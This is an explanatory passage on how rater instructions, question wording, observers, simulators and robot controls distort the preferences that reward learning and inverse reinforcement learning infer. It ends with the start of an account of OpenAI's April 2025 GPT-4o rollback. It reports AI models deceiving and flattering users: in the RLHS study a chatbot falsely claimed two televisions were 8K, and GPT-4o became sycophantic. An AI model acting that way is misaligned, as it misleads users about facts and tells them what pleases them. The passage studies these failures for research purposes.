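V(start) is the highest score the van could get from the square where the route begins, and V(end) is the highest score it could still get from the square where the route stops. A perfect route has a regret of 0. Lower regret is better, so the order of the routes changes in the formula:

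P(A preferred to B) = σ(regret of B − regret of A)

Suppose each move subtracts one point, reaching the goal adds 50, and each coin adds one point the first time the van reaches it. (In the real game, coins stay in place and count again.) The van starts four moves from the goal, so the best possible score is 50 − 4 = 46. Route A goes three moves away from the goal and collects two coins. Route B goes three moves toward the goal.

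| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best score still to come | 50 − 7 = 43 | 50 − 1 = 49 |
| Regret | 46 − (−1 + 43) = 4 | 46 − (−3 + 49) = 0 |

Two people who want the same thing can give opposite answers if one goes by partial return and the other by regret. By partial return, A leads by two points, and a person chooses A with a probability of σ(2), or 0.88. By regret, B leads by four points, and a person chooses B with a probability of σ(4), or 0.98.

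Regret seems to describe people's choices better than partial return does. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two routes that each lose two points, although one is optimal and the other has a regret of 4. Partial return predicts an even split, but most people would presumably pick the optimal route. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), by several of the same researchers, had already proposed regret and found that it fit people's comparisons better.

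A learner with the wrong assumption about how people choose can conclude that something good is bad. Suppose people choose B 98% of the time because they go by regret, but the learner assumes they go by partial return and knows every score except the value of a coin. Under that assumption, the 98% implies that B's partial return is four points higher than A's. Both routes have three moves, so only A's two coins can account for the difference, and the learner concludes that each coin is worth −2. The van would then avoid coins that everyone considers good.

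Knox and colleagues studied a learner that can give every move on every square its own value. It learns how far each move falls short of the best one, rather than the reward. In the example, moves toward the goal get 0, while moves away get −1 with a coin and −2 without. A van that learned these values exactly would still drive perfectly, which may be why the usual assumption works well in practice despite describing people poorly. But if an error makes a loop back to the same square appear to earn slightly more than zero, the van may go around it forever and never deliver anything.

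When outcomes depend on chance, there is a third possibility. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is a poor decision. Suppose a $2 ticket has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $500, so it is worth 50 cents on average. Buying it carries a regret of $1.50 whether or not it wins. The *change in expected return* counts what actually happened:

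change in expected return = partial return + V(end) − V(start)

This comes to $498 for a winner, −$2 for a loser and $0 for someone who bought no ticket. It therefore ranks the winner first, while regret ranks the person who bought no ticket first. When chance plays no part, the change in expected return is regret with the sign reversed, so both predict the same choices.

### Numbers beside the routes

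The researchers tried three ways of moving people toward one measure or the other, then ran two follow-up experiments. The table shows how often people chose the route that the target measure ranked higher. The last column shows whether training on the changed group's answers produced near-perfect driving more often than training on the control group's. Near-perfect means above 0.9 on a scale where random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1.

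| What changed | Target measure | Control group | Changed group | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Poor |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
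| Question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
| Question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Question, with chance | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| Question, with chance | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In the experiment with numbers on the screen, 39 people saw each route's partial return, labeled "score". Another 43 saw each route's regret, labeled "opportunity cost", along with the two figures used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw only the routes. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, and all three groups had seen both measures while practicing, but the numbers still had a large effect on their choices.

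No developer could use this method in practice, because calculating the numbers requires the reward the developer is trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues included it to test how easily people can be influenced.

The effect on the learned reward is less certain, because the groups did not judge the same mix of routes. For training, the researchers added a second round of comparisons in which one route ended early. These made up about 46% of the partial-return group's data but 21% of the control group's. The next experiment showed that learning from partial return depends heavily on such comparisons. The partial-return group's data might therefore have produced a better reward even if both groups had judged the same way.

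People don't always follow a displayed score. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics study, five volunteers compared animations with each one's total reward shown above it. In some comparisons, most of them preferred the animation with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy or indirect. The researchers had offered the number only as a tiebreaker. It may also matter that awkward movement is easy to see, whereas regret is hard to judge by eye.

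### Lessons in scoring

The researchers recruited ten people per group for the training experiment, and each person judged 50 pairs of routes. Some learned to calculate partial return, which the lessons called "score so far". Others learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the partial return plus V(end). Since both routes in a pair began on the same square, the one with the higher possible final score also had the lower regret.

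Participants practiced on three sets of six pairs and got feedback on the last two sets. The lessons also covered what to ignore, so people learning partial return, for example, were told not to pick a van just because it looked likely to score more later. The final question also changed, from which path people preferred to which had the highest score so far, or the highest possible final score.

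That makes the results hard to interpret as preferences, because the trained groups were answering an arithmetic question. The groups also differed in how much they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), people who had learned partial return averaged 4.2, and people who had learned regret averaged 6.3. So people in the partial-return group often gave answers they did not personally agree with.

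The training toward partial return changed the answers as intended, but the learned reward was poor. When both routes have three moves, a learner that assumes partial return can't determine how many points a move gains or loses, because adding two points to every move adds six to each route and leaves the gap between them the same. But if each move goes from losing one point to gaining one, the van should stay on the road as long as possible instead of hurrying to the goal.

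Comparisons in which one route ends early can resolve this question because the two routes have different numbers of moves. The researchers deliberately included many such comparisons in the experiment with numbers on the screen, but here they mostly chose routes at random. When they added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the goal early, the learned reward improved. Even if people answer as the learner assumes, the questions must also provide the information needed to infer the reward.

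A follow-up tested whether the training carried over to a new game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth and the scores are different. Training toward partial return carried over, but training toward regret had no detectable effect on the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that fatigue is the reason. On seven-point scales, people trained toward regret found it harder to stay focused than those trained toward partial return (2.4 against 1.2) and felt less able to work out the measure they were taught (4.6 against 6.0), although they agreed with it more often.

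A difficulty of 2.4 out of 7 is still close to "very easy", so exhaustion is unlikely to fully explain the result. The researchers also point out that the untrained group already based its choices largely on regret, which left less room for improvement. But in the delivery game, training had raised agreement from a similar starting point. Perhaps people found it hard to work out the best score in a game they had only just learned.

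Training toward regret still improved the learned reward in the new game, even though the answers agreed with regret no more than before. The researchers judged these improvements by looking at the performance curves, without a statistical test, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Only the wording

Changing the question is the easiest of the three methods. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" A second group saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", meant to encourage people to judge paths by partial return. A third saw "Which path reflects better decision-making?", meant to encourage them to judge by regret. The researchers chose the wordings by voting on their own suggestions. Each group had nine people because the researchers could not find a suitable tenth for one group while they could still be sure the pool of available participants was the same.

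Asking about immediate outcomes moved answers about 10 points toward partial return, a statistically significant change. Asking about decision-making did not significantly change agreement with regret. People may already have been judging the decisions without being asked to.

The follow-up with chance added tunnels that send the van to another tunnel at random. Entering one is a good gamble when the van is far from the goal but a bad one when it is close. Neither new question made people's answers fit its target measure significantly better. But "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which was meant to bring out the change in expected return, made answers fit the *regret* formula significantly better. As with the screens for labeling tweets, the effect of a change was hard to predict, even for the people who had designed the task.

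The small groups also make the statistical evidence look stronger than it is. The tests treat each answer as independent, although about 500 answers came from ten people. If answers from the same person correlate at 0.05 (an invented figure), 500 of them carry about as much information as 145 independent ones.

Removing people who failed the checks may have made the groups less comparable too. In the training experiment, the researchers excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. In the question experiment, they excluded 33 of 60 people. They lost the records of how many they excluded from the experiment with numbers on the screen.

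### Accurate data or steered answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present all this as a way to get better data. Every learning method relies on an assumption about how people answer, and if people answer differently, its results misrepresent what they want. Researchers usually look for a more realistic assumption. This study instead helps participants express their goal in the way the method assumes, without changing the goal itself. That may also allow simpler methods or require fewer comparisons.

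The lessons and numbers did more than help people understand the game. The researchers argue that better understanding should have made the answers fit both measures better, whereas each group's answers in the main experiments fit its own target measure best. Better understanding may still have played a part, since the answers of people trained toward regret also fit partial return somewhat better than the control group's did.

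The results are less reassuring when nobody knows the true reward. Suppose a developer asks which path has better immediate outcomes, and people choose Route A 88% of the time. The developer's system assumes that they chose by regret, and again the only unknown is the value of a coin, c. If the best possible continuation is included, Route A is worth 40 + 2c and Route B is worth 46. The 88% preference implies a two-point lead for A, so the system concludes that a coin is worth four points. The van would then drive away from the goal to fetch coins, although everyone who answered wanted it to go straight to the goal.

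In the delivery game, the researchers would notice this because they know that a coin is worth one point. A developer trying to learn people's values has no such answer to check against. The raters may not notice either, since each sees only one version of the question. Anyone who wanted a particular result could choose the wording that produces it without lying.

Raters' beliefs about the system can also change their answers. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car, which drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. Beforehand, one group watched a video of the car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched no video.

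The analysis included 46 people per group. Those who had seen the crashes leaned more toward the cautious clips than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. If ties are ignored, a random member of the crash group would give more cautious answers than a random member of the good-driving group about 66% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

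Such a shift can be an improvement. Regret is calculated as if the van will drive perfectly after the route ends, but a route along a cliff is a bad choice for a van that steers badly. In a simulation with artificial raters, Dandekar and colleagues trained a vehicle that moved at random half the time. It scored −7.4 on average when the raters knew this and −8.5 when they assumed perfect control. A vehicle with perfect control scored 7.9 when the raters knew it had perfect control and 3.5 when they believed it moved at random half the time. Accurate beliefs also worked best for a vehicle that moved at random 30% of the time. But a vehicle that did so 10% of the time scored 3.1 when the raters assumed perfect control and only 1.5 when they knew the truth.

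Dandekar and colleagues therefore distinguish *truthful calibration* from manipulation. A developer informs raters by showing them a representative sample of how the system currently behaves, but manipulates them by hiding its failures to get more favorable answers, even if the video and the screen look the same. This test is useful for judging information about a system, but it doesn't settle whether to ask raters about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making", because both are honest questions and neither is a neutral version of the other.

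Whether it is legitimate to shape raters' answers also depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: extending the designers' judgment, providing independent evidence, and exercising authority over how the system should behave. The paper argues that the choice of role depends mainly on the standard for judging answers to the question. For instance, whether a substance is toxic at a given dose doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

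Training raters to follow a rule seems unobjectionable when their job is to apply the designers' judgment. It can also help raters who provide evidence, as long as it teaches them how to examine the material without telling them what to conclude. It is hardest to defend when raters are supposed to decide for themselves, because a developer who steers their answers is making part of the decision for them. The participants who gave partial-return answers they didn't agree with were applying someone else's rule, so their data would be misleading as a record of what they wanted.

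Shaping is already normal for chatbots, since commercial raters work from written guidelines. D'Alonzo and colleagues point out that developers also filter out or merge the disagreements that remain, so the data reflects a narrow view of what a model should do.

### From routes to chatbot replies

The difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when people compare single replies. If training treats a reply as the whole task, nothing comes afterward and V(end) is 0. V(start) is the same for both replies because they answer the same message. The reply with the higher reward therefore has the lower regret, by the same margin. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and expect their methods to be more useful for training language models on longer tasks.

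Knox and colleagues note that developers commonly train chatbots as if each reply were a separate task, even when it belongs to a conversation. But a reply can affect what happens next. Suppose someone asks for help with a tax form without naming the country. One reply guesses the country, which is worth two points now but only one more over the rest of the conversation. Another asks which country, which is worth nothing now but five points later. People who go by immediate value would choose the guess 88% of the time. People who consider the whole conversation would choose the question just as often, because it is worth five points in total and the guess is worth three.

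Advice also affects people after the conversation ends. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), chatbots gave advice on shopping, restaurants and courses, and a language model played both the customers and the raters. When the raters judged the shopping advice immediately, their satisfaction rose steadily during training while the customers' purchases got worse. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had that resolution, when neither did.

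When the raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before judging, training improved both their satisfaction and the purchases. The chatbot trained this way also did better in a study with human participants. Liang and colleagues changed what the raters knew, not the wording of the question, so their results don't show that asking about "better decision-making" would help. A rater who doesn't know which televisions are 8K can't tell good advice from bad, however the question is phrased.

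## Drivers and robot operators who show a machine what to do

Unlike the players in the delivery game, who compared routes that somebody else had planned, demonstrators do the task themselves, and a system learns from the recording. Nobody has to word a question or interpret a scale, but demonstrations are still collected under particular conditions, such as with an instructor in the passenger seat, a tracker under the dashboard, or a joystick that makes every movement slow. The robotics experiments on these conditions recorded demonstrations for machines, and most also trained machines on them. The driving studies come mostly from road safety, medicine and insurance, and the studies of risk attitudes from psychology and economics.

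### One yellow light, with and without an observer

Inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals behind a person's behavior, has to allow for people who don't always do what is best for them. It therefore usually assumes only that they choose better options more often. For a choice between going through a late yellow light and stopping, this assumption can take the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula:

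P(go) = σ(U(go) − U(stop))

U is utility, the value of an option to the driver. The developer estimates P, the probability that the driver goes, from how often the driver went, then calculates the difference in utility between going and not going as ln(P/(1 − P)).

In an invented example, a driver goes through 70% of late yellow lights when alone and 30% with an observer in the car. The method infers a gap of +0.85 from the first set of recordings and −0.85 from the second, a difference of 1.69 before rounding. The lights were no more dangerous the second time, and the driver only wanted to make a good impression. But the model must attribute the difference to something. Suppose it has only two terms:

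U(go) − U(stop) = value of the time saved − cost of the risk

If the time saved is worth 2 points, the penalty for risk must be 1.15 points when the driver is alone and 2.85 points when the observer is present. The developer would infer a dislike of risk about two and a half times as strong from the observed drives as from the solitary ones.

A system that only copied the observed drives would stop at more yellow lights than the driver normally does. A system that used the dislike of risk inferred from those drives would also be too cautious in other situations. Suppose the driver has to pull out into a gap in traffic, which carries the same risk but saves 3 points' worth of time, and the observer has no opinion about it. The driver pulls out 86% of the time, whether or not the observer is there. A car that chose by the same formula, but with the inferred dislike of risk, would pull out only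 54% of the time.

The inferred goals don't have to be true if they only help a machine copy what someone does, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, but they do if the developer wants to know what the person cares about.

### The same people in a simulator and on the road

Simulators let people safely demonstrate what to do in dangerous situations. *Beyond Basics*, a study of simulator realism, explains the two standards researchers test them against. A simulator has *absolute validity* if people drive the same way in it as on the road. It has *relative validity* if a change such as drinking alcohol has a similar effect in both, even when the measurements differ. Relative validity is enough for many safety studies, but a system that copies speeds and distances needs the measurements to match those on the road.

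A simulator can meet the first standard on one measure and fail it on another. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, people drove on real roads and in a simulator after taking a cannabis drug or a placebo. On placebo, they weaved within their lane about equally in both settings (19.6 cm on the road and 20.3 cm in the simulator), but they followed other cars differently. When the car ahead changed its speed by 10 km/h, they changed theirs by about 12 km/h on the road but only about 10 in the simulator, where they also reacted sooner (after 2.3 seconds instead of 2.8). Judging from the statistics, only about a dozen people did the car-following test. A car trained on the simulator data would still respond less strongly to the traffic ahead than these people do on the road.

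Speed is also less reliable in a simulator, because drivers get fewer cues about how fast they are going. *Validation of a driver model for energy consumption simulations of road vehicles* (2026) tested eight professional drivers in a simulator with a real Volvo truck cabin. It sets aside the speed at which they entered curves, because the reduced cues probably affected it. It also says that no simulator, however sophisticated, makes drivers behave exactly as they would in real traffic. According to research reviewed in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a more realistic simulator does not reliably produce more realistic driving.

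Some of the differences may be ordinary variation. In an experiment described in the same paper, individual drivers in a line of cars on a real road behaved quite differently from one run to the next. A developer who compared one simulator drive with one road drive could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the simulator.

The literature is moderately favorable to simulators. *The Drives for Driving Simulation* examined 61 reviews of simulator research, of which 36 addressed whether simulated driving corresponds to driving on the road. Twenty-two found that it does, seven that it doesn't, and seven had mixed results. But a correspondence may mean only that people who drive badly in one setting also drive badly in the other.

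In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024), 18 pedestrians tried to cross in front of a self-driving car, once at a real crosswalk and once at a virtual copy of it. They were more cautious in virtual reality, even though nothing could hit them there, and also more curious. A car trained on the virtual crossings could predict that people will hang back when in reality they would step out.

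### A tracker, a parent or a friend in the car

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American insurer that offered customers a discount for letting a device track their driving. The data covered more than a million customers from 2012 to 2016, according to *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Drivers who accepted the device became 30% safer while it monitored them.

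Safer drivers were also more likely to accept monitoring, so the recordings looked better than ordinary driving both because of who volunteered and because volunteers drove more safely while monitored. In an invented example, the average customer has a 10% chance of an accident in a year, and the average volunteer has a 9% chance, which falls to 6.3% during monitoring. Recruiting a representative group would correct the difference between volunteers and customers, but not the larger drop during monitoring.

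The recordings affected the premiums of the insurer's customers, so the 30% is a poor estimate of the effect of observation alone. It is more relevant to a company that pays demonstrators only for recordings without mistakes, because those demonstrators also have money at stake.

A device may have little effect if nobody important to the driver sees what it records. *In-Vehicle Feedback With or Without Parent Communication Training and Teenage Driving Behaviors*, a randomized trial from 2026, counted risky events such as speeding over 160,095 trips by teenagers. The control group had 101.3 events per 1,000 miles. Teenagers who received only feedback on their driving did no better, with 106.3. When their parents were also trained in how to talk to them about driving, the rate was 77.7, 23% below the control group's. The feeling of being watched may explain this drop, but so may the parents'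 skill in those conversations.

Passengers can make driving safer or more dangerous. *Learning to Drive Safely*, a review of research on learner drivers, reports that a teenage passenger doubles a novice teenager's risk of a fatal crash, while an adult passenger lowers the risk for drivers of all ages. But *Technology-Based Interventions, Assessments, and Solutions for Safe Driving Training for Adolescents* describes a study using cars fitted with cameras and sensors, which found that teenagers had a higher crash risk alone than with passengers. The two results may be compatible if many passengers in the second study were parents or sensible friends.

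An experiment that varied the passenger's attitude supports this explanation. In *The Effect of Teenage Passengers on Simulated Risky Driving Among Teenagers*, 112 young men and 115 young women drove through intersections in a simulator, some just after other players had excluded them from a computer ball game. Among the excluded drivers, both men and women took more risks with a passenger who seemed to approve of risk than with a passive one.

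In the yellow-light example, an approving friend might raise the driver's 70% to 85%. The inferred gap would then be 1.73, the risk would seem to subtract only 0.27 points, and the developer would conclude that the driver hardly minds danger. A developer who knows only that someone was watching can't tell whether to adjust the inferred dislike of risk up or down, or by how much. *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, a 2026 review, accepts that observation changes behavior but says researchers don't yet fully understand how much.

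### Robots that learn the operator's pace

People who teach robots also have to deal with the controls. They can guide the arm by hand, or operate it remotely with a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or gestures. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people teach a robot arm three tasks in each of three ways. The researchers then replayed each recording at least three times, unless doing so was unsafe, to see whether the robot succeeded. The table shows the average length of a demonstration and the share of replays that succeeded.

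| Control | Put a peg in a bowl | Touch a point with a probe | Wrap a cable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding by hand | 17.4 s, 88.0% | 19.5 s, 83.0% | 24.0 s, 58.1% |
| Joystick | 26.1 s, 99.2% | 39.2 s, 80.3% | 65.3 s, 53.1% |
| Hand gestures | 38.2 s, 92.7% | 41.6 s, 72.2% | 74.8 s, 48.8% |

The goal was the same with every control, but wrapping the cable took nearly three times as long with a joystick as by hand. The joystick users were slow because they were working out which button to press, but a learner that treated pace as a choice would infer that they valued slowness. Their slow demonstrations were more reliable only for the peg, which the robot could simply pick up from above.

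Vanc and colleagues replayed recordings without training a system on them, but Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, trained systems on theirs. One person practiced equally with hand-guiding, a virtual-reality controller and a spacemouse (a small joystick that moves in all directions), then recorded 100 demonstrations with each control for each of three tasks. The researchers trained a separate *policy*, the program that chooses the robot's next movement, on each set.

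Policies trained on hand-guided data did best at opening a drawer and turning over a glass. Hand-guiding was a poor choice for pressing the pump of a sanitizer bottle. The recording contained the position of the robot's hand but not how hard the person had pushed, so the first replay failed. The researchers' correction got the robot to press the pump but left jerky movements in the training data.

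Li and colleagues also asked 12 students to try all three controls. Most preferred hand-guiding for a single task, but most would use a remote control to collect data at scale, because guiding the arm by hand is tiring and every recording has to be replayed. A developer who lets demonstrators choose may therefore get data from the less intuitive control. Mixing the two kinds of data helped. For the glass, a policy trained on a mixture of 100 demonstrations succeeded in 75% of trials, compared with 70% for one trained on 100 hand-guided demonstrations.

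Policies also learn the operator's pace. Researchers commonly speed up their videos of robots by two to ten times, according to *DemoSpeedup* (2025), which assumes that robots are slow mainly because human demonstrations are slow. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a model on remote-controlled demonstrations and on others in which people carried the gripper in their hands. To find where the slowness occurs, they used the model to predict how fast people carrying the gripper would have moved along the remote-controlled paths. Compared with the remote operators' speed, the predicted speed was 57% higher near grasps and releases and 28% higher in between.

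Remote operators slow down most at delicate moments, as a careful person would. People who hold the gripper in their hands slow down much less at those moments, which suggests that much of the operators' apparent care comes from having to control the robot remotely. The two groups came from different datasets, so differences in their tasks could explain some of the gap.

Moon and colleagues compared discarding slow demonstrations with retiming them. They trained a real robot to stack cups from 412 demonstrations given with a handheld gripper. A policy trained on all of them took 6.0 seconds and succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts. A policy trained only on the shortest quarter succeeded in 9 of 30, probably in part because it had far fewer examples. When the researchers kept all 412 but gave them the timing of the shortest quarter, the robot took 3.5 seconds and again succeeded in 29 attempts.

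*EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) used the pace of people working with their own hands as the reference for a better robot pace. Operators used a 3D mouse to make a robot straighten a rope and move a small tower of blocks. The researchers then filmed people doing the same tasks by hand, divided each task into phases such as approaching and grasping, and sped up each phase of the robot recordings to match. The times in the table are averages for successful attempts.

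| Timing of the training data | Rope | Tower of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 12 of 20, 14.8 s | 11 of 20, 14.5 s |
| Four times faster throughout | 11 of 20, 5.9 s | 5 of 20, 4.9 s |
| Based on human hands | 16 of 20, 5.6 s | 17 of 20, 12.9 s |

With 20 attempts per task, some of these differences could be luck. But the pattern makes sense, because swinging a rope quickly helps to straighten it, while moving quickly topples a tower. No single correction for operators being too slow would have suited both tasks.

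However, the robot did not move at full human speed. The cameras recorded people at about 20 frames per second and the robot at about 10, and the method compared frame counts rather than seconds. If a movement takes a person one second and the robot four, the method compares 20 frames with 40 and doubles the robot's speed instead of quadrupling it. For the tower, the speed-ups ranged from about 1.2 to 2.1 times. Matching human speed would have required about 2.4 to 4.2 times, and the robot failed 15 of 20 attempts when all its movements were four times faster. The experiment therefore supports copying where people speed up and slow down more than it supports copying how fast they move.

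### Asking how much risk a person will accept

If demonstrations are a doubtful guide to a person's dislike of risk, a developer could try to measure it directly. An assistant that books flights or invests money needs some such measure. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a report funded by OpenAI, divide the job into three steps:

1. Collect people's behavior or judgments about uncertain choices.
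2. Fit a model of the risk attitudes that would produce them.
3. Use the model to choose actions the user will approve of.

Much of their third paper concerns the first step. Economists usually do this by offering people lotteries. Charles Holt and Susan Laury published a list of ten choices in 2002, each between a safer option that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a riskier one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount rises from 10% in the first choice to 100% in the last. The safer option is worth 16 cents more on average in the fourth choice, but the riskier one is worth 18 cents more in the fifth. People who care only about the average therefore switch to the riskier option at the fifth choice, and cautious people switch later. In Holt and Laury's studies, between 56% and 81% of participants were cautious in this sense.

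Choices like these closely resemble the comparisons that reward models learn from, so a developer could easily train on them. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against it when the lotteries are hypothetical. People who would really receive the money were more cautious than people who only imagined it. Raising the stakes made people more cautious when the money was real but made little difference when it was imaginary. Answers also depend on how the question is asked. For example, people are more cautious when they sell a lottery than when they buy one. The most cautious person on one test may not be the most cautious on another, and no standard adjustment can convert one result into the other.

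Clatterbuck and colleagues have more confidence in two other sources. They consider actual behavior, such as a person's trades in an investment app, more *valid*, meaning that it better captures the attitude a developer wants to know about, though records of behavior may not show which alternatives the person considered. They consider general self-reports more *reliable*, meaning more consistent. In a survey of 22,000 Germans, answers to a simple question about willingness to take risks predicted people's choices in experiments with real money.

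The report therefore suggests asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10 and sorting them into five classes. In its example, an assistant would get users who answer 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and those who answer 9 or 10 one hour before. The assistant would then adjust to what the user does in each area of life, without assuming that a daring traveler is also a daring investor.

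A larger analysis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports some of this advice. It compared 358 measures of risk preference using data from 579,114 people. In the table, reliability is the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, and agreement is the average correlation between measures of the same kind.

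| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported frequency | How often did you drink alcohol last week? | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The tasks do badly, as Clatterbuck and colleagues would expect. But measures of different kinds barely agree, with average correlations of about 0.1 or less. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who is more daring than most people on one measure has only about a 53% chance of being more daring than most on a measure of another kind, compared with 50% by chance. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability*, a 2025 study of three other measures, cites 0.5 as the minimum correlation for two tests meant to measure the same thing. Even the self-ratings correlate with each other less than that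 on average.

This is a problem for the plan to start with a self-rating and refine it by watching what the user does. If the two hardly agree, the second stage will often replace the self-rating instead of refining it. The German survey doesn't contradict this, because a large study can detect a connection far too weak to use for setting up one person's assistant. Weak agreement between measures also means that a change in one, such as the lower risk ratings that teenagers gave after hours alone, is poor evidence of a change in the others.

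Better lottery tests probably wouldn't solve the problem. Bagaïni and colleagues found that the reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well they agreed with each other. Different measures may capture different things. For instance, how often people take a risk depends partly on opportunity, since someone without a car can't speed. Some pairs of measures agreed well, with correlations up to about 0.8, so a developer who needs to know how someone drives may do reasonably well by asking about driving.

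### Correcting for the observer or the joystick

A developer might reply that a machine should learn from careful demonstrations, since people may be taking care in order to teach it good behavior. If the developer considers careful driving better and only wants to copy it, the observed drives need no correction.

But this defense applies only when demonstrators chose to be cautious. The people with joysticks didn't decide that wrapping a cable should take a minute. Slow movement isn't always careful either, since the robot that learned to straighten a rope at its operators' pace failed more often than the faster one. A recording of someone slowing down before a grasp doesn't show whether the person was being careful or struggling with the controls.

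Another reply is that a learner can take the conditions into account. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration as the person's own way of acting after it has passed through a "modifier" that represents the control. In the yellow-light example, the modifier could be an extra term:

U(go) − U(stop) = value of the time saved − cost of the risk − d × observed

Here "observed" is 1 when someone is watching and 0 otherwise, and d is the penalty for the observer's disapproval. The developer can use both sets of recordings to calculate that d is 1.69 and that the penalty for the risk is 1.15 whether or not anyone is watching.

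For this calculation, the developer needs a record of whether an observer was present on each drive. The developer also needs drives without an observer, by the same driver or by people who are otherwise alike. The insurer's volunteers and other customers were not otherwise alike. If every drive had an observer, the developer could learn only that risk and disapproval together subtract 2.85 points, because any split between them would fit the recordings equally well. The robotics researchers got their second set of data from handheld grippers and human hands. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make a robot move faster than some demonstrator has shown.

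A clumsy control can also hide a preference without pushing it in either direction. Many learning methods include a number β for how reliably people do what they prefer:

P(A) = σ(β × (U(A) − U(B)))

Suppose an operator prefers A by 2 points. They choose it 88% of the time with an easy control (β = 1), but only 73% of the time with an awkward one (β = 0.5). A learner that assumes β is 1 in both cases will infer from the awkward control that the operator prefers A by only 1 point, half the true amount. The 73% figure alone is consistent with either a weaker preference or a more awkward control.

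More recordings can settle some of these questions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that watching someone in a few well-chosen situations can rule out many rival accounts of their goals. For example, a developer could vary how long the red light lasts to learn how much the driver values time. But the result assumes that the person always acts optimally.

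Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They treat behavior as the product of two unknowns, a person's goals and the way the person turns goals into actions, and prove that behavior alone can't separate the two. A driver who wants to avoid crashes and does so would leave the same record as one who wants to crash and always chooses the worst way of doing it. They also prove that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably rule out badly wrong ones.

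The yellow light is a less far-fetched example of the problem. Suppose the developer has perfect records showing that the driver goes through 70% of the time when alone and 30% when observed. One explanation is that the driver wants to go and hides it from the observer. Another is that the driver wants to stop but gives in to impatience when alone. If the observer's effect is the same size in both explanations, they predict the same recordings in these situations and any others. But the developer would need to correct the observed drives if the first explanation is right, and the solitary drives if the second is.

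Choosing between them takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, here a decision, such as the choice of baseline, about which behavior counts as the driver's own. Knowing in general terms how people are irrational may not be enough either. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that the behavior of people who give extra weight to the immediate future generally doesn't contain enough information to work out what would be best for them. Such a person might take $100 today over $110 tomorrow but wait the extra day if both payments were a month away.

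The developer can also ask the driver which of the two ways of driving the car should copy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) notes that demonstrating is often an inefficient way to communicate what one wants, since it is much easier to request coffee at eight every morning than to make it at eight for several days while a machine watches. The driver's answer would add information missing from the recordings, but it would be a self-report, which may match the driver's behavior no better than self-reports about risk usually do.

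## Feedback from ordinary use: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot company that learns from its own users could avoid many of the distortions caused by observers, deadlines and awkward controls, because users ask about things that matter to them, at their own pace. OpenAI learned partly in this way when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025. The update made the model so *sycophantic* (eager to flatter and agree) that the company withdrew it within days. This evidence comes from a commercial AI system, but OpenAI supplied much of it and has not released the underlying data.

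### Released on Friday, withdrawn on Monday

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account. The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

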